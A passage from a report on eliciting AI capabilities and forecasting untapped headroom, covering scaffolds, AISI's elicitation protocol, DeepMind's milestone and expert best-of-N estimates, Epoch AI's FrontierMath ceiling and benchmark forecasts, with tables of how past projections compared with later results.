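Specialised scaffolds do not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial products with METR's default scaffolds. One of METR's is a simple loop of actions and results, and the other adds a second agent that gives advice before every action. Neither product seemed to outperform METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The two cases involve different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a scaffold matters most when it removes a specific obstacle, and that switching between competent scaffolds that already avoid the obvious obstacles may add little.

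The results also make it hard to choose a typical gain for a forecast. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues concluded from public Holistic Agent Leaderboard data on scaffolds that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold someone is using as which model. For cybersecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions reports that outside teams used scaffolding to reveal greater abilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

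### How AISI standardised its experiments

Testers can always find some way to improve a score, so there is no clear point at which they have done enough, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). AISI has tried to make the work more consistent. In July 2025, AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments, with a checklist that covers three areas:

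- Scientific rigour: researchers choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning process.
- Shared knowledge: they report results in a standard format and include the techniques that failed.
- Craftsmanship: they fix glaring failures, make sure that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help.

Keeping test data separate guards against the inflated gains that Mitra and Mahmud measured when the optimiser saw the test questions. Reports of failed techniques are useful for a labour curve because a record of successes alone understates the effort involved. If teams also recorded their hours and the tools they started with, evaluators could begin to compare curves from different teams. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as evolving norms and has set up a working group to develop them.

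AISI also hopes elicitation experiments can give a cheap indication of what future models will do, which is different from estimating a current model's untapped capability.

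## How past projections compared with later results

To test a headroom estimate cleanly, researchers need to make the projection in advance and then apply stronger elicitation to the same model. Forecasts checked against newer models are weaker evidence, because better models and better elicitation both raise scores.

Many large gains on a single model cannot be compared with a projection because nobody made one beforehand. For example, Palisade Research raised the number of InterCode-CTF tasks that GPT-4o solved from 43 to 79. This proves that the model had untapped capability, but not that anyone could have estimated it in advance.

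### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Some tasks are so hard for a model that a tester sees no success in any practical number of runs. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate the success rate anyway. In their milestone method, the tester divides the task into stages, starts the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and multiplies the success rates of the stages.

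Suppose a task has two stages, and the model passes each one time in 20. Its chance of completing the task is 1 in 400, so a tester who makes 100 full runs has a 78% chance of seeing no success. Only about five of those runs reach the second stage. If the tester instead makes 100 attempts at each stage, they can expect about five successes at each, and can multiply the two success rates to estimate the chance of completing the task. According to *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, the variance of this estimate is 9.5 times lower than that of full runs, for roughly the same computation.

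The method assumes that the model must pass the stages in the planned order, and that it is as likely to pass a stage from the prepared state as from the state it would have reached by itself.

### Counting an expert's help

If the model cannot pass a stage, Phuong and colleagues turn to a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and the tester sorts them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

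1 / (i·(i + 1))

If an expert picks the first, third and first continuations over three steps, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2.1%.

These factors add up to 1 over all values of i, so they form a valid probability distribution. But the distribution is a convention and does not depend on how often the model makes progress. Each step halves the estimate even if every continuation would work, so a model that always completes a ten-step task would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024.

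*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains why no conversion formula can fix this. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing a message, halves the estimate but makes the task barely harder. With enough trivial steps, an easy task gets the same score as a hard one.

### Ten tasks with measurable success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could complete often enough for a direct comparison. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each stage. They chose tasks in which each stage depends on the one before, which favours the milestone method. The table shows the share of full runs that ended with the right answer, followed by the two estimates. Figures in brackets are the upper limits of the milestone method's 97.5% intervals.

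| Task | Full runs | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Debug a script | 40% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 25% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 5.5% |
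| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |

The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, by 14 percentage points on average. On seven of them, the success rate in full runs was above the upper limit. Chance in the 100 full runs might explain three of these misses (marathon pace, Collatz and Secret Santa), but the other four are too large to explain that way.

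Expert best-of-N underestimated the model's success rate by an average of 55 percentage points, even though the researchers excluded runs that failed despite the expert's help. The doubling task, which has eight stages, shows the cause. Picking the first continuation at all eight stages gives an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%. This matches the reported estimate, but the model completes the task 96% of the time.

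To replace expert best-of-N, the researchers proposed having the expert record the share of sampled continuations that make progress at each step, then multiplying those shares. This was much better, but it still missed the success rate in full runs by about 20 points on average and underestimated it on eight tasks. The researchers concluded that only full runs were reliable enough for critical decisions.

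This is a rare direct test on the same models, and the errors were mostly underestimates of capability, which are the more dangerous kind. However, testers need these methods for tasks that a model completes perhaps once in thousands of attempts, and no task in the experiment was nearly that hard, so the size of the error on such tasks is unknown.

### Why stages and prepared states mislead

Most of the milestone method's error came from successful routes that the stages left out. Højmark and colleagues regraded the same full runs, counting a run as a success only if the model had also submitted the right result for every stage in the right order. On the scavenger hunt, 79 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 met the stricter standard. Across the ten tasks, the stricter grading removed about 12 of the 14 points of average error.

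A model may leave the planned route by completing the stages in a different order or guessing the result of a stage it failed. One stage in the experiment had only 12 possible answers, so a guess would be right one time in 12. On the marathon task, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but a model used marathons per hour. Models also sometimes worked out a result without submitting it. The method suits tasks with practically only one route, such as downloading Bitcoin software, creating a wallet and generating an address.

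The estimate also depends on which prepared state is used. On the task of modifying a program twice, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the first stage in seven of 100 attempts, and its solutions were poor. When the researchers started the second stage from those solutions, the model almost never passed it, and the estimate for the whole task was 0.1%. Starting the second stage from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%. A tidy human solution can make the next stage easier than it would be in practice, but the researchers found that such solutions can also make it harder.

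The model succeeded once in 100 full runs under the strict grading. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so it does not establish which estimate was closer. But changing only the starting state moved the estimate more than 40-fold.

### A published bound of 1 in 2,700

Phuong and colleagues used the milestone method on tasks related to self-proliferation, in which an agent might acquire resources or set up its own infrastructure. On a four-stage task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every stage. From these 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% probability, under their assumptions, that the chance of completing the task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700.

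Almost all of this reassurance comes from the multiplication. Under the same assumption that every success rate is equally likely at first, ten failed runs of the whole task would support an upper limit of only about 28%.

Multiplying the stages' success rates can greatly underestimate the chance of completing the whole task if the stages share a cause of success. Suppose a model understands the instructions in 10% of trials and passes all four stages in those trials, but fails every stage in the rest. Each stage tested separately would have a 10% success rate, so the product would be 0.01%, even though the true chance of completing the task is 10%.

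In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues reanalysed this record in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. They counted each try at a single stage as one attempt. The answer depends on how much progress a failure erases.

| After a failed attempt | Attempts covered by the record |
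|---|---|
| The agent returns to the start | 169 by an algebraic bound, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| The agent keeps every stage it has passed | 10 |

The algebraic result and the result for an agent that keeps its progress both follow from the same success rate. If the model passed each stage 8.8% of the time, it would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 attempts. At that rate, the chance of passing four stages in a row is about 1 in 16,600. An agent that returns to the start after a failure needs four passes in a row. That run could begin at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the agent's chance of success is at most 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, so its chance is 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with 11.

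The same 40 failures therefore cover a number of attempts that varies more than 16-fold, depending on a feature of the task that cannot be inferred from the failures. Both answers also assume that the prepared states represent the ones an agent would reach by itself, and that there is no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues' results as a reason to be cautious about this.

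The reanalysis covers a different quantity from the original bound and included no new runs of the two Gemini models, so it does not show whether 1 in 2,700 was right.

### Epoch AI's 70% ceiling

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that further runs of all the models it had tested would together solve at most 70% of the problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers. Testing this directly would require running the same models again, including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, with more attempts, more tokens or better tools. The records Epoch AI has announced since then are for newer models, so they don't directly test the estimate.

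One of these, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 50% on these tiers. This neither supports nor contradicts the ceiling, because the older pool of models had together already solved 57%. The score also doesn't show how many of the problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved were ones no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI had proposed counting those separately, because they suggest a real advance, whereas success on previously solved problems may only mean better reliability.

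Counts of newly solved problems are available for Tier 4, a set of 48 research-level problems that the 70% estimate did not cover. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, all models together had solved 13 of them. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The total reached 20 when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, so newer models had solved seven of the 35 previously unsolved problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of these using a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

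GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 successes in one run also exceeded the combined total of all earlier runs, so an evaluator who had used that total as a ceiling for the next model would have set it too low.

There are a few repeated tests of the same model, though none checks the 70% estimate:

- GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in the ChatGPT web app and six in Epoch AI's own scaffold. They were not all the same ones, and the two runs together solved eight, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports.
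- GPT-5.4, given ten more runs on Tier 4 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 38% of the problems at least once, including one that no model had solved before.
- GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of FrontierMath's Open Problems, a separate collection, when Epoch AI first tested it. Two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, later got it to solve one. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve the same problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's scaffold.

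The Open Problems result is the most interesting because other people solved a problem with a model that had scored zero. It is a same-model comparison only if that problem was in the first test, and Epoch AI had not predicted how many problems further work would solve.

A difference between two scores for the same model is not always evidence of untapped capability. OpenAI's FrontierMath results for o3 and o3-mini differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computation, but also that it may have tested the models on a different set of problems, 180 instead of 290.

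### What the faulty problems do to the ceiling

Epoch AI's estimate had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in all four tiers. Epoch AI wrote in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that it believed most of the flags were valid. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch AI's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the models in broadly the same order.

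Some errors leave a problem solvable, so the 42% cannot simply replace the 10% in the original calculation. But suppose a third of the 290 problems had errors that made a correct answer count as wrong, and the models had solved none of these.

| | Original assumption | If a third were unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problems | 29 | about 97 |
| Highest possible score | 90% | about 67% |
| Share of solvable problems already solved | 63% | about 85% |
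| Share of unsolved problems that were unsolvable | 23% | about 77% |

The highest possible score in this example is below the 70% ceiling, so the models could not have reached that ceiling with any number of attempts. The example also weakens Epoch AI's check of GPT-5, in which the model failed 132 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems. About eight of those ten would have been unsolvable as written, so repeated failures at them would not be evidence about the model.

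The true share was probably somewhat lower than in this example, since some flags may have been wrong. But errors in the answer key almost certainly caused part of the flattening, so the original ceiling probably underestimates what the same models could do on the corrected problems. Measuring the difference would require running those models on the new version.

### Forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, with a different kind of projection, for models that did not yet exist. The team included researchers from Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour.

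The method has two steps. The researchers first fitted a straight line to the release dates and ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's rating to its benchmark score. By extending the line to January 2026 and reading the score from the curve, they obtained these forecasts:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public agents |
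|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The simple scaffold had three tools and allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The forecasts for the best agents also used results from public leaderboards, where teams had put more work into each benchmark. The difference between the columns therefore partly reflects elicitation, but the best agents at different dates used different models as well as scaffolds.

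The paper gives one comparison for a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a gap of about 29 points. The higher score was already available when the researchers made their forecasts, so the comparison measures headroom but doesn't test a projection.

On Cybench, the forecast for the best agents was too low. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released before the end of 2025, averaged 89% on the 35 puzzles the company ran. Even if the model had failed the other five every time, it would have scored 78%, 12 points above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the growing use of computation while a model is working. They also noted that people had put much less effort into Cybench agents than into SWE-bench agents. The result does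 not show how much of the gap came from these causes and how much came from faster improvement in the models.

The SWE-bench Verified forecast is hard to score because the benchmark turned out to be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. Neither a result near 87% nor one in the low 80s would clearly show whether the forecast was right.

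The uncertainty for RE-Bench is too large for an early result to be strong evidence about the method. The researchers' best guess was that models would reach the expert score in December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

The method's past accuracy also gave limited support for an 11-month forecast. When the researchers tested the method on 38 older models, the typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points. Some of those tests covered periods as short as two months.

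### How few clean tests there are

The table adds the main same-model forecasts from earlier sections to the cases above. Most of the successful forecasts extended a curve to more effort of the same kind, and the researchers who made them also checked them. No evaluator in these cases published a headroom figure that another team then tested on the same model with a stronger method.

METR's rerun of Claude Opus 4.5 comes closest to comparing a projection with a later result, but METR made no numerical forecast and only raised the token limit.

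| Projection | Date | Basis | Later result | Same model? | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ten tasks, milestone method | 2024 | Success rates of stages | 14 points higher on average in full runs | Yes | Too low |
| Success on ten tasks, expert best-of-N | 2024 | Expert's choices | 55 points higher on average in full runs | Yes | Too low |
| Gemini 1.0 completes "Implement paper" in under 1 in 2,700 trials | 2024 | 40 failures from prepared states | Reanalysis without new runs | No new test | Unknown |
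| Worst answer among up to 90,000 queries on dangerous topics | 2025 | 100 to 1,000 queries | Off by 1.7 powers of ten on average | Yes | Too low in 34% of cases |
| Reinforcement learning at two to three times the computation | 2025 | S-shaped curve | Close to forecast | Yes | Small error |
| Pass@1,000 on four tests | 2026 | 64 attempts per task | One to four points higher on three tests, slightly lower on one | Yes | Mostly too low |
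| Second half of 12-hour runs | 2026 | First 6.5 hours | Typical error below one point | Yes | Small error |
| Claude Opus 4.5 gains from more than 8 million tokens | February 2026 | Rising curve | Almost no change at 32 million | Yes | Too high |
| At most 70% of FrontierMath's lower tiers | October 2025 | Shrinking gains and a guess | 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, many faulty problems corrected | No | Probably too low for corrected problems |
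| 66% on Cybench | February 2025 | Trend across models | 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 35 of 40 puzzles | No | Too low |
| 87% on SWE-bench Verified | February 2025 | Trend across models | Audit found faulty tests | No | Unclear |
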